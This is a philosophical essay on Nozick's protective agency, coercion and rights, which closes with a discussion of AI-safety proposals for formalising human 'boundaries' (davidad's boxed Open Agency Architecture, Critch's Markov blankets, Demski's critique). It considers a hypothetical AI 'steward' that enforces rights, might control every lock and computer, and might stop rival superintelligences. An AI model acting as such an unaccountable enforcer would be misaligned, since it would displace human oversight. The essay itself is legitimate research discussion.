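| Independent | What the agency may do | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| **Outlaw:** sets out to violate rights, or is reckless or negligent about them | Suppress the activity | Nothing |
| **Safe:** known to be about as reliable as the agency | Leave them alone | Nothing, since there is no ban |
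| **Moderately risky:** not an outlaw, but noticeably more likely to punish the wrong person | Forbid them to use their methods on its clients | Compensation to anyone whom the ban disadvantages |

The Marlows decide whom to punish by a vote at supper, which probably makes them moderately risky. The agency may object only to that procedure. It is not entitled to take their rifles, since owning a rifle harms nobody unless the owner later decides to misuse it.

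Every method of punishment sometimes convicts innocent people, so the agency needs a standard for which methods are too unreliable to allow. Making a method stricter usually lets more guilty people go. For example, drawing lots and punishing only a tenth of the people we convict would prevent nine out of ten wrongful punishments but do little to deter crime. Because reasonable people will strike this balance differently, Nozick held that people in a state of nature must tolerate methods roughly as reliable as their own and may forbid only those that are far more dangerous.

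Nozick also denied that the agency may insist on approving every method in advance. If individuals had this right, a criminal could refuse to approve any method and then punish everyone who tried to punish him. The agency cannot have the right because it has only the rights that its clients transfer to it. However, Nozick thought that people are entitled to see evidence that a method is reliable before they submit to it, and that they may resist until they have seen it. An agency acting for its clients would therefore publish a list of the methods it accepts. He admitted that it would take "a brave soul" to use a method not yet on the list, so in practice the agency comes close to having the power to approve every method in advance.

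Independents who use safe methods cause a different problem because, as Warren observes, the agency has no grounds for shielding its clients from a method it does not consider risky. If the Marlows replaced their vote with a careful hearing, the agency would have to let them punish the horse thief. If every independent were this careful, the agency would have nobody to stop. Nozick could say that it would still be checking everyone's methods, but it would hardly have a monopoly if it found nothing wrong with any of them.

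The agency might try to avoid these difficulties by arguing that the Marlows benefit from the peace it keeps and so owe it their cooperation. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart defended a similar principle, that people who benefit from others' restraint in a joint venture must accept the same restraint. Nozick's counterexample is a neighbourhood where 364 other adults each spend a day running a public address system, and you have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thought you need not give up a day when your turn comes, since you never agreed to the scheme and may value a free day more than a year of broadcasts. The Marlows can say the same about the agency's peace. A ban on their enforcement must therefore rest on the danger they pose or on something wrong with what they are doing.

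### What if the man they punish is guilty?

The agency's right to protect its client is easy to explain if he is innocent, but harder to explain if he really stole the horse. A thief has no obvious right against a punishment he deserves, and he cannot transfer to his agency a right he does not have.

One solution is to say that everyone, guilty or innocent, has a procedural right not to be punished until others have established their guilt by a fair and reliable method. The client could then authorise the agency to enforce this right for him. Nozick was not sure that people in a state of nature have procedural rights, so he tried to reach the same result without them. He proposed that if you know an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, you may not do it until you have checked, as well as anyone feasibly could, that the condition holds. Everybody knows that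 punishing someone violates their rights unless they are guilty. The Marlows have not checked properly, so they may not punish the client even if he is guilty.

Nozick compared the Marlows to someone who takes an object from a stranger without knowing that the stranger stole it. This person violates none of the stranger's rights but still does something wrong. Nozick added that anyone who has reliably established that another person broke this rule may punish them for it, so the agency may punish the Marlows.

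Mack objects that an act can be wrong even if others may not forcibly prevent it. It might be wrong of me to abandon a friend who has always helped me, but nobody may lock me up for it. On a theory of side-constraints, people may use force only against those who violate rights or threaten to. If the Marlows have not violated any right of the thief, punishing them seems to violate *their* rights. To justify punishing them, Nozick seems to need the procedural right he was trying to do without.

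When the Marlows come to punish the agency's client for stealing a horse, the agency does not know whether he is guilty. It may hold them off while it finds out, just as you may stop a game of Russian roulette without knowing whether the chamber is loaded. If it finds that he stole the horse, it must let them punish him. Nozick thought it would also owe them something for the delay, which it could recover from the client if he had falsely claimed to be innocent.

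Punishing the Marlows after they have punished the right man is much harder to justify. Nozick compares people who use unreliable methods to a man who plays Russian roulette on someone when the gun does not fire. But the man's victim had a right not to be shot at, whereas the thief deserved his punishment. The agency may well need the threat of punishment, since it cannot be everywhere to stop people in advance. However, Nozick himself said that some ways of deterring people from using bad methods are impermissible.

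### A right that only the strongest can use

The agency claims only rights that the Marlows also have. Everyone may resist an unreliable method of punishment, whether or not they have joined an agency. But this right includes a right to stop other people from exercising it wrongly. If the agency and the Marlows each think the other is exercising it wrongly, only the stronger can act on its opinion. Nozick called the result a de facto monopoly, one that exists in practice without any legal or moral privilege. It covers only the agency's own clients, so the agency may not interfere if two independents are happy to settle a quarrel by their own methods.

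Sanders, in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, imagines an independent called Joe Bock, whose porcelain rocking chair has been stolen. Joe identifies thieves by reading tea leaves. He regards the long investigations of the Robert Nozick Agency as a dangerous superstition, because the agency might some day convict him. He has checked several of its verdicts against the tea leaves and found most of them wrong. Joe has the same reason to forbid the agency's methods as the agency has to forbid his.

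Nozick can say that Joe is mistaken, because the right covers only methods that really are unreliable, and sincerely believing that a method is unreliable does not make it so. But this applies to the agency as well. Suppose an independent has discovered that the agency's best detective plants evidence, and the agency sincerely doesn't believe her. She is within her rights to resist, and the agency wrongs her if it punishes her for resisting, but nobody else is strong enough to stop it.

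Nozick recognised that when two groups each consider the other's methods very dangerous, no procedure seems likely to settle their disagreement, and that people living under a state can face the same conflict. That is true, but he was trying to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. A monopoly can avoid violating rights only if it judges other people's methods well enough. Nozick agreed that might does not make right, and being the strongest does not improve a monopoly's judgement.

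### What does the agency owe?

The ban leaves some independents unable to credibly threaten to punish the agency's clients, so the clients can rob them without much fear. Nozick therefore held that the agency must compensate them. Let *P* be the price of the agency's basic policy, *M* the money an independent would otherwise have spent on self-protection, and *S* any further amount they could comfortably spare. The agency owes *P* − (*M* + *S*). It owes nothing to anyone who could buy the policy without being disadvantaged.

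In an invented example, an independent spends 40 a year on protecting herself and can't spare any more. A basic policy costs 100. Once she stops protecting herself, she has 40 to put towards the policy, so the agency owes her 60. The table shows how this changes with her circumstances.

| Money she spent on self-protection | What she could comfortably add | What the agency owes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 60 |
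| 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 0, because she used only her own time | 0 | 100 |
| 40 | 60 or more | 0 |

In the third row, protecting herself might have taken a lot of effort, but she cannot buy a policy with the effort she saves. If the agency gave her less than 100, she would have to take paid work or go without protection, and Nozick said the agency may not limit her to those two options.

Suppose there are 100 independents like the woman in the first row and 900 clients. The agency owes 6,000 in total, or about 6.67 per client. If all 100 independents had protected themselves using only their own time, it would owe 10,000, or about 11.11 per client. Both per-client amounts are modest compared with the 100 that a policy costs.

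One uncomfortable result of this rule is that if the Marlows can easily afford a policy, the agency may forbid them to punish its clients and pay them nothing. The only justification for stopping them is then the danger of their methods. The agency also protects the independent only against its own clients, so she may still have to spend part of the 40 guarding against other independents, though the calculation assumes she can put all of it towards the policy. If this costs her 10, she has only 30 left for the policy, and by the same reasoning the agency should owe her 70.

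Warren worries that subsidies would reward people for refusing to join. Clients might leave to get the lower rate, and the agency would then have to charge the remaining clients more. Suppose 200 clients leave and the agency owes each of them 60. It must now pay a total of 18,000, or about 25.71 for each of its 700 remaining clients, which could persuade others to leave. Nozick expected few people to leave, because the agency compensates only those who would be disadvantaged by buying a policy and covers independents only in disputes with its clients. As clients leave, that cover becomes less useful, which gives people a reason to come back. Whether this would keep the agency stable depends on how many of its clients are poor and how much they fear the other independents.

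Childs found this offer absurd. He complained that the agency takes away your right to enforce your own rights, and that as compensation Nozick "will give us nothing less than the State". This is slightly unfair, as Warren recognises, because Nozick allows independents to refuse the protection. Nozick also allows the agency to pay them in money. But Childs is right that the ban stays in force whether or not they accept. An independent who values making her own decisions more than safety may think that no protection policy makes up for what she has lost.

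Nozick had a better answer to the charge that the agency takes from some people to help others. Its clients owe the money in return for their own extra security. He imagined an agency that sold two policies, one of which covered theft and assault but not risky private punishment. People who bought only this policy would not have to contribute, since the agency would not ban anyone from such punishment for their sake. To his own surprise, he reached a similar result about insurance. If a society may forbid people without liability insurance to do things such as driving, it must help those who cannot afford the insurance to buy it.

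Nozick admitted that the operators of an ultraminimal state might never compensate the independents, in which case it would not become a minimal state. His account assumes that people generally do what morality requires of them. The independents cannot force the agency to compensate them, because it is by definition stronger than they are.

In his 2026 assessment, Warren concludes that this last stage of Nozick's argument fails, even if Nozick meant to show only that a minimal state could arise justly. If rights are boundaries that others may cross only with consent or in a few kinds of emergency, the agency violates them by imposing the ban. If we weaken rights enough to permit the ban, Warren sees no principled way to stop there, and the same reasoning could justify a much larger state. Warren calls his analysis friendly to Rothbard, and names Mack and Bader as prominent libertarian philosophers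 who substantially agree with Nozick.

The first half of Warren's dilemma is too hasty, because his own account of aggression does not clearly allow anyone to stop a drunk driver. We already accept some restrictions on people who have not hurt anyone, and it is hard to see how any society could do without them. The second half is more convincing. Nozick did not say how much risk justifies a ban or what counts as a disadvantage, and in practice the dominant agency would decide both for itself.

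## Is stopping interference itself interference?

A protector has to use force even if it judges every case correctly. The protector's paradox is that enforcing non-interference requires interference. The valley agency's clients pay it to stop other people from interfering with them, and it does so by interfering with those people. If a robber's conduct is wrong because it interferes with someone, it is hard to see why the agency's conduct is any better.

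The paradox combines two questions that need separate answers: whether a protector may use force on someone who is violating another person's rights, and whether it may wrong an innocent person to prevent more wrongs by others. A guard who pulls a robber off his victim has to answer only the first question, but an agency that wants the Marlows' rifles has to answer the second.

### Hindering a hindrance

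The standard answer about violators comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argued that coercion, though a hindrance to freedom, is consistent with freedom when it opposes a wrongful hindrance to freedom. Suppose a man builds a barricade across a public road and the agency tears it down. The agency has hindered him, but it has removed only an obstacle he had no right to put there, and he may still use the road like everybody else. Kant's argument would not allow the agency to break his legs as well, since that would be a new hindrance.

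Nozick's constraints give the same answer, because they forbid aggression but leave people free to defend themselves. He argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that whatever legitimacy a state's coercive power has comes from the moral prohibitions that it is permissible to enforce. So if anyone may pull a robber off his victim, a guard may too.

Whether stopping interference is itself interference depends on how we define the word. On a moralised definition, only acts that violate someone's rights are interference. Kant's argument uses this definition. A robber's victim hinders the robber by fighting back, but the argument does not entitle anyone to restrain the victim, because only wrongful hindrances count. On a non-moralised definition, you interfere with people whenever you prevent them from doing something, whether or not they had a right to do it. A guard who stops a robber interferes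 with him only on the non-moralised definition.

A protector could not treat non-interference in the non-moralised sense as a side-constraint. If it could never prevent anyone from doing anything, it could not stop a robbery. It could try to minimise total interference, but non-interference would then be a goal, as it is for a utilitarian of rights. Bader's *Liberty and justice* similarly associates the non-moralised idea of liberty with the view that liberty is a good to promote, and the moralised idea with the view that it is something to respect. Anyone who wants a protector to observe side-constraints therefore needs the moralised definition.

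### A trespasser in a field

Bader distinguishes three positions that you can be in with respect to an action:

- You are *free* to do it if you have no duty not to do it and nobody is preventing you in a way that violates your rights.
- You are *unfree* to do it if you have no duty not to do it but somebody is preventing you in a way that violates your rights.
- You are *not-free* to do it if you have a duty not to do it.

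Someone can also make an action impossible for you without making you unfree. If we both want the last mushroom in an unowned wood and I pick it first, you can no longer have it, but I have not violated your rights.

Suppose one of the agency's clients owns a field between a village and a river. Pike, a labourer who owns no land, walks across the field to fetch water. He breaks no fence and damages no crops. The owner objects, and two of the agency's guards take Pike by the arms and march him back to the road.

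If the owner has the right to keep people out, Pike had a duty not to enter and was not-free to cross. On the moralised definition, the guards have therefore not interfered with him, but he has interfered with the owner. On the non-moralised definition, the guards have interfered with Pike, because he was walking peacefully to the river and they stopped him. But perhaps the villagers have an old right of way across the field, which the owner has forgotten. The table shows what difference this would make.

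| | Do the guards interfere with Pike? (moralised) | Do the guards interfere with Pike? (non-moralised) |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner may keep Pike out** | No | Yes |
| **Pike has a right of way** | Yes | Yes |

Somebody watching from the road would see the same events in both cases. To apply the moralised definition, the guards must know who has which rights over the field. If they are wrong about those rights, they can interfere with Pike while believing they are preventing interference.

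### What the moralised definition leaves out

The American legal scholar Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that a government coerces people even when it only protects property. The economist Thomas Nixon Carver had held that such a government merely prevents non-owners from using force against owners. Hale replied that the law also forbids non-owners to use the property peacefully. A government that protects a field leaves the owner alone but forces everyone else to stay off unless the owner consents.

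In the Wisconsin case *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes*, which Open Casebook's *Ownership* reprints, a company had to deliver a mobile home, and the easiest route crossed land belonging to Harvey and Lois Jacque. The Jacques refused permission, but the company ploughed a path through their snow-covered field anyway. A jury awarded them $1 in nominal damages, a token sum for a wrong that causes no measurable loss, and $100,000 in punitive damages. The circuit court set aside the $100,000, but the state's supreme court restored it in 1997. A penalty that large is hard to explain if property law protects owners only against violence.

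Hale thought the effects on people without property were more important. If they have no money, they may not eat food unless its owner agrees. They may not grow their own because somebody owns the land, and they need an owner's permission to use the machinery to make goods to sell. They therefore work on an owner's terms to avoid starving. Hale concluded that property law coerces people into working for factory owners, although he thought workers also coerce their employers by threatening to withhold their labour. He did not think something was wrong just because it was coercive.

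He also found it circular to define coercion as wrongful pressure. If pressure counts as coercion only when it is wrong, we cannot show that it is wrong by pointing out that it is coercive. In Pike's case, the owner cannot justify the guards' actions by saying that they did not interfere with Pike, because on the moralised definition that claim already assumes they were entitled to remove him.

G. A. Cohen applied a similar argument to poverty in *Freedom and Money*. A woman who cannot afford the fare to visit her sister in Glasgow is physically able to board the train, but the staff will stop her or put her off. Cohen accepted, for the sake of argument, his opponents' view that freedom is the absence of interference by other people, and argued that even on this view she lacks freedom, not just the means to use it. An airline that turns away a passenger without a ticket blocks her way, just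 as the state does when it turns away a passenger without a passport. But on the moralised definition, the poor woman was never free to board without paying, so she has lost no freedom.

Cohen thought that people in societies with private property often fail to notice how far money determines what they are free to do. Anyone who claims that a minimal state restricts nobody's freedom makes the same mistake, unless by "freedom" they mean the freedom to do what one has a right to do. Cohen did not conclude that societies with private property are worse or less free than others, since every society gives people some freedoms and denies them others.

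Cohen also counted people as unfree to do something if they never try it because they know that others would stop them. If Pike stays on the road from now on, the guards need never touch him, but he still can't cross the field. The owner could get the same result by building a high wall. In *Once more into the breach of self-ownership* (1998), a reply to the libertarian Jan Narveson and another critic, Cohen argued that interference cannot be properly distinguished from prevention, either conceptually or morally. This matters for a steward, which might rely mostly on prevention. If it controlled every lock and every computer, it might rarely need to use force, yet people could still be unable to do a great deal.

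### Can rights settle who is interfering?

One libertarian reply is to reserve "coercion" for physical violence. An article in Mises Daily criticises the economist Friedrich Hayek for applying the word to nagging, when a nagged spouse is free to leave. This reply has some force against Hale, who used the same word for an employer who withholds a job and a policeman who makes an arrest. But it doesn't help the owner of the field, because only the guards used physical force. To call Pike the aggressor, a libertarian has to say that Pike invaded the field, and he invaded it only if somebody had the right to keep him out. Mack makes the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing that aggression itself seems to need explaining in terms of rights people already have.

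Hillel Steiner gave a more ambitious reply. He required rights to be compossible, meaning that everybody must be able to exercise all their rights together. *A Review of Hillel Steiner's An Essay on Rights* quotes his reason: a principle of justice that gives contradictory verdicts on the same action cannot be put into practice until someone modifies it. If the owner has a right to keep Pike out and Pike has a right to cross, then Pike's crossing is both forbidden and permitted, so at least one of these is not a genuine right. *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* compares rights to right-of-way rules at road junctions, which get drivers home sooner because they don't have to stop at every crossing and argue about whose journey matters more.

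The best answer to the charge that enforcing rights is self-defeating is that rights are compossible, meaning that everyone can exercise theirs without conflict. If so, a protector can stop one person from breaching rights without preventing that person from exercising any of their own. The guards still prevent Pike from doing what he wants, but they don't have to violate his rights to protect the owner's.

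However, many different sets of rights are compossible. The owner might have the sole right to enter the field, or Pike might. Steiner thought two people's rights are compossible only if the actions they permit do not overlap, roughly in the things, places and times involved. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) argues that this is too strict, because actions can overlap without making one another impossible. For example, two villagers can use the same path on the same morning. So a public right of way could pass the compossibility test, as private ownership does. Libertarians have used Steiner's requirement to defend property rights, while Steiner himself combined it with a radically egalitarian division of the world's resources.

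Bader similarly concludes that moralised liberty cannot justify a system of property, because we have to know what people are entitled to before we can say when they are free. Nozick had argued that liberty upsets any attempt to keep holdings in a fixed pattern. Even if everyone starts with equal shares, people will pay to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who will end up richer than the rest unless somebody interferes. But an egalitarian who also uses a moralised definition of liberty can say that people have no right to upset the equal shares, and so lose no liberty when the state stops them. Nozick's argument works only if the fans are already entitled to spend their money as they like.

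The moralised definition is still useful once we know what rights people have, because a protector can then use it to identify which acts would breach a constraint. Nozick also tried to derive some of those rights from the idea of side-constraints itself. He thought that the best explanation for such constraints is that people are separate individuals, and that this supports a ban on aggression. But even if he was right that nobody may sacrifice Pike for the owner or the owner for Pike, we cannot work out from this who owns the field.

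### Innocent threats and innocent shields

Even if everybody agreed about who owned what, a protector would still have to deal with people who endanger others through no fault of their own. Nozick defined an innocent threat as someone who innocently plays a causal part in a process and would be an aggressor if they had chosen to play it. In his example, someone throws a man down a well, and he will crush you at the bottom unless you disintegrate him with a ray gun. He would survive the fall if you did not fire. An innocent shield is someone who poses no threat but is in the way of the only means of stopping one. For example, an aggressor might strap innocent people to the front of his tanks so that nobody can hit the tanks without hitting them too.

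Kant's argument does not obviously cover these cases. The falling man is about to hinder you, but he has done nothing wrong, and it is not clear how he could have lost his right not to be killed. Nozick also noticed that if you fire at the falling man, you may become an innocent threat to him, in which case he might be justified in firing back. The people on the tanks might likewise be justified in shooting at those trying to destroy the tanks. In either case, both sides would be fighting in legitimate self-defence.

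Mack explains a distinction that can help make sense of such a fight. You have a liberty-right to do something if you have no obligation not to do it, and a claim-right if others have an enforceable obligation not to interfere. Perhaps you and the falling man both have a liberty-right to fire, but neither has a claim-right that the other hold back. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't much help a protector at the top of the well. You and the falling man can each look after yourselves, but the protector has to decide which of you to save when neither has violated anyone's rights.

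Nozick limits who counts as a shield. Torturing an aggressor's innocent child who is nearby might make the aggressor surrender, but the child is not shielding anyone. The defenders would be using the child to change what the aggressor does, whereas they hit the people on the tanks only because those people are in the way. Taking the Marlows' rifles is far less terrible than torturing a child, but it works in a similar way. The agency would take the rifles to change what the killers do, not because the Marlows are blocking its path to the killers.

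Nozick left the problems of innocent threats and innocent shields unsolved, though he said that any view which makes non-aggression central must resolve them at some point. Most people never have to decide such cases, but a protector responsible for millions of people would probably need a policy on harming innocent people who are in the way of stopping a threat before it first used a weapon.

### Is it irrational to refuse?

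Philosophers call the objection that side-constraints are irrational the "paradox of deontology". Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Suppose a gunman is going to murder three people, and the agency could prevent this only by killing an innocent woman.

Samuel Scheffler made the paradox famous in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Any fact about the woman that makes it bad for the agency to kill her, such as that she has a life of her own to lead, seems equally true of each of the three people the gunman will kill, and so seems to count three times over in favour of saving them. Scheffler found no satisfactory reason to forbid harming people when doing so would bring about the best outcome, although he defended a prerogative not to sacrifice oneself for it.

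As Mack reads Nozick, murder's wrongness does not depend on its bad results, so comparing the results of one murder with those of three cannot settle what the agency may do. Mack adds that if the agency were allowed to kill a woman to prevent three other murders, neither she nor anyone else would be inviolable.

Nozick explained inviolability by comparing people with tools. If someone lends you a tool on condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless you would gain more than a certain amount, you can't use it entirely as you like, but it is still a tool. Likewise, a rule that lets others kill the woman whenever enough lives are at stake limits how they may use her, but still lets them treat her as a means. Kant told people never to treat anyone merely as a means. Nozick pointed out that if Kant had meant this as a goal, he would have told them to minimise such treatment.

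Frances Kamm developed the idea of inviolability into an argument about moral status. She distinguishes what happens to people from what others may do to them. If the agency refuses to kill the woman, the gunman murders three people, but it remains true of all four that nobody may kill them as a means of saving others. If killing her were permissible, fewer people might die, but all four would be people whom others may kill for that purpose. The three would therefore also have a lower status under a morality that permitted the agency to save them this way.

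Shelly Kagan objected that there is more than one kind of status. A morality that lets the agency kill the woman makes people less inviolable but more "saveable", because it lets others do more to rescue them. It is not obvious why inviolability should matter more, especially to the three people who are about to die. Even if inviolability is the better status to have, that does not prove we have it.

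Kamm's and Mack's replies answer the charge that side-constraints are irrational. A protector can try to reduce other people's rights violations while refusing to use certain means, just as a doctor can save as many patients as possible without killing one for his organs. The replies do not prove that there are side-constraints, and Mack thinks Nozick failed to explain why, except perhaps in a catastrophe, rights always outweigh other considerations.

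### The person who has violated nothing

Once we know what rights people have, a protector can therefore stop a violator without contradiction, but it is only as neutral as that assignment of rights. If it enforces the field owner's right to keep people out, Pike will hardly see it as neutral. In *Force and Freedom*, a book on Kant's political philosophy, Ripstein (2009) describes a related difficulty, the problem of unilateral choice. Some person or group has to formulate, apply and enforce the law. Each step requires a choice, and the power to make that choice must be reconciled with the freedom of the people it binds.

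If a steward protected both states and individuals, lives could depend on which of them held the right against outside interference. Suppose a government began to massacre some of its own citizens. A steward that gave the right to states would have to leave the government alone, while one that gave it to each person could stop the massacre without interfering, in the moralised sense, with anyone. Nozick thought the case for non-aggression was, if anything, stronger between individuals than between nations, because nations contain people whom outsiders might legitimately intervene to protect.

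The hardest cases involve people like the Marlows, who have violated nobody's rights but whom a protector wants to stop as a precaution. Kant's argument does not support seizing their rifles, because the Marlows have not wrongfully hindered anyone. If they have a right to the rifles, the seizure is interference on both definitions. The agency could avoid this result by deciding that no family has a right to own so many rifles. The Marlows would then be violators, and disarming them would no longer count as interference in the moralised sense. But a protector that could change people's rights whenever it wanted to stop them would not be bound by those rights.

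Nozick tried to avoid this with his principle of compensation for people whom a precautionary ban disadvantages. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argued that this solution is "radically mistaken" and that the reasons for its failure reveal the limits of starting from a state of nature. A steward would face the same problem when it stopped someone from building a rival superintelligence. It could not justify this by saying that it was only enforcing a treaty under which nobody has a right to build one, because a builder who had harmed nobody and never agreed to the treaty could ask who was entitled to take the right away. The steward would be in a stronger position if it could identify a person's boundary without first deciding what rights they have, perhaps by tracing the flow of cause or information around them.

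## Can a person's boundary be defined without first deciding what rights they have?

A human guard can tell a harmless tap on the shoulder from a punch without a definition of assault, because he grew up among the people he protects. A machine can learn much of this from human writing, as today's language models do. But if its builders want to prove, before they switch it on, that it will not assault anyone, they have to define assault in terms that a proof can use.

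David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, had such proofs in mind when he proposed the Open Agency Architecture in 2022. A superintelligence would stay inside a sealed system and send out plans for limited tasks. People would use a plan only if they could verify that it met certain safety criteria. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) quotes one of these criteria, that the plan must not violate "the natural boundaries of humans".

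One way to define a person's boundary precisely is to start from rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that AI systems should respect negative rights, which protect people from outside interference. An act would comply if a particular system of adjudication would rule that it did, and the AI would learn to predict the rulings. This gives the AI a moral boundary, but somebody has to decide what rights people have. The proposal also covers only civilian AI and sets aside military and security uses as more complicated, so it would not cover a steward that has to use force.

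Some AI safety researchers hoped to avoid arguments about rights by using an informational boundary, which is defined by the flow of causation or information around an agent.

### A boundary made of information

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, published the most detailed definition of a boundary in 2022. Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, an index that Lakin keeps under the name Chipmonk, quotes Critch's examples, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard and a national border. Critch wanted to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. We can tell whether a bacterium's membrane is intact without knowing what, if anything, the bacterium wants. Critch also speculated that many kinds of agents could agree to respect boundaries, because information and causation mean the same thing to all of them. Such an agreement would be very useful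 to rival powers trying to write a steward's instructions.

Critch divides the world at each moment into four parts. For Pike, the labourer who crossed the field to fetch water, they might be:

- the *viscera* (*V*), everything inside him, including his thoughts
- the *active boundary* (*A*), the features that his inside mainly controls, such as his speech and movements
- the *passive boundary* (*P*), the features that the outside mainly controls, such as what he sees and hears
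- the *environment* (*E*), everything else, including the field and the guards

The active and passive boundaries together should form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two other sets. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about one side gives us no more information about the other. Critch calls his version "directed" because influence goes out through *A* and comes in through *P*. It is also approximate, since no living thing is perfectly sealed. His full definition of a living system adds that the boundary and the viscera together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

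To measure how far a real boundary falls short, Critch defined infiltration. At each step in time it is

I(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ).

I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a question with two equally likely answers. The formula measures how much Pike's next inner state and action reveal about the present environment, beyond what we could learn from his present inner state, action and senses. A matching formula for exfiltration measures how much information leaks out of him. Critch then combines the values from each time step into one figure, for example by taking the average or maximum.

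Suppose the environment is a single bit, set by a new coin toss at each step, and Pike's inside is also a single bit. His senses and actions never change. The leakage depends on how the environment affects his next inner bit.

| Pike's next inner bit | Uncertainty about the toss after we look inside him | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the toss | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A copy that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
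| A separate coin toss | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The 0.47 comes from the standard formula for uncertainty, −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9. We start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss, so seeing the unreliable copy removes 0.53 bits.

This fits Critch's formula because each toss is new, so Pike's present state carries no information about it and taking that state into account makes no difference. If someone tossed the coin once and left it on the table, an exact copy would leak 1 bit at the first step and nothing afterwards, since Pike's inner bit would already match the coin. The example illustrates only the measure of leakage, because a single bit doesn't make decisions and so isn't a living system.

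If Pike instead sees the result of each toss before it affects his inner bit, he learns every result perfectly, but the infiltration is 0 because the information comes in through his senses. Critch's measure therefore separates telling a man something from putting the thought into his head, which is close to a distinction we care about morally.

But the number of bits is a poor guide to how badly someone has been treated. Suppose an unseen sniper is certain to shoot a woman at noon, and her passive boundary contains only what she sees and hears. Because the shot is certain, we learn nothing new about the sniper from her death, so the infiltration is 0. If the chance of the shot is one in a thousand, and she will otherwise live, the infiltration is about 0.011 bits, far less than for a copied coin toss. Averaging over time would make it smaller still. We could also include the state of her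 skin in the passive boundary, but then the bullet would arrive through an approved channel, as a sound does.

### The surgeon and the robber

Dalrymple wanted boundaries for a moral purpose. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), he said his ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He did not expect boundaries to cover everything. Cancer, for instance, develops inside the patient's own boundary, so a rule against crossing boundaries gives a protector no reason to treat it and might forbid treatment.

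Dalrymple saw that this creates a problem for surgery. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut her open to remove a tumour, but a protector that only watched for blades going through skin would stop the operation, and neither patient nor surgeon could override it. He thought the solution was "boundary protocols", rules by which agents open their boundaries to one another. He credited the idea to Critch but did not see how to work out the mathematics.

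Critch sketched the beginning of an answer with two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, which open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it if Bailey's own decision process keeps working and leads Bailey to open up. The surgery case looks similar, because the surgeon operates only after the patient has decided to allow it.

A reader of Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, pointed out that cells often let viruses in, much as they let in nutrients, and could not see how to tell the two apart without mentioning preferences. Critch could reply that the virus wrecks the cell's decision process, whereas nutrients keep it running. This seems right for a deadly virus, but people can also suffer serious wrongs that leave their ability to decide intact.

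Robbery is hard to classify without first deciding what rights people have. When a man with a knife says "your money or your life", the threat reaches his victim through her ears, and her own decision process leads her to hand over her purse. A baker who says "pay or leave the bread" also gives her a choice, but he has a right to keep his bread, while the robber has no right to kill her. To know whether her consent counts, a protector has to know what each man was entitled to threaten, so it needs a theory of rights.

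### What does it take to pierce a boundary?

Other readers pressed for a definition of crossing, or "piercing", a boundary. Dalrymple's reply to Lakin's post gives one that improves on simply counting bits. It uses a model in which the outside world affects a person only in the normal ways, and compares its predictions with those of a model that allows any kind of outside influence. An act pierces the person's boundary if it makes the first model predict worse, relative to the second, than it would have without the act. This handles the sniper better because it compares the woman's death with what would have happened if he had not fired, regardless of how likely the shot was.

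Dalrymple applied the definition to several cases.

| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech comes through the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all their sources of food | Almost surely not | A safety plan needs separate goals, such as supplying food and clean water |
| Walling up their house with concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can normally walk from one street to another |
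| Showing them an advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the persuasion is of an ordinary kind |

He called advertising a weak point of the concept and suggested that superhuman systems might have to be forbidden to communicate with people at all. It is at least as troubling that, on Dalrymple's definition, someone who burned the valley's crops wouldn't cross anybody's boundary. Most people would say that this person had attacked the farmers, and Nozick would say that they had violated the farmers' property rights.

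Dalrymple added that more concrete does not pierce the boundary of someone who is already effectively imprisoned, because we no longer expect them to walk anywhere. This points to another problem. The definition measures departures from what is normal for a person, and a kidnapper can change what is normal for someone by holding them long enough. A theory of rights avoids this problem because a hostage keeps the right to leave however long they are held.

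Commenting on Lakin and davidad's dialogue, miyazono asked when a fetus gets a boundary of its own and whether, if the boundary depends on staying alive, euthanasia is always a violation, even when the patient asks for it. Breathing near someone exposes them to carbon dioxide and pouring them a drink exposes them to alcohol, and miyazono could not find one rule for how much of either is too much. For property and the sovereignty of communities, miyazono suggested choosing boundaries that match existing laws and customs, which vary widely. That would make a steward easier to build and introduce, but its makers would be taking those boundaries from the law rather than from the flow of information.

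### Can a blanket follow a grasshopper?

The objections so far assume that we can at least find an agent's informational boundary. Demski (2023) argues against this in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is normally a fixed set of variables in a model of the world. If each variable describes one small region of space at one time, we have to choose the regions before we know what will happen in them.

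*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this with a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. A blanket drawn around the regions on the left will enclose only air whenever the grasshopper hops right, and one drawn around both sides will always enclose some air as well as the grasshopper. A fixed blanket works for agents that stay still or move predictably, but hardly any agents do.

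If we instead build a model with a variable for "the grasshopper", wherever it goes, we have already identified the grasshopper and don't need the blanket to find it.

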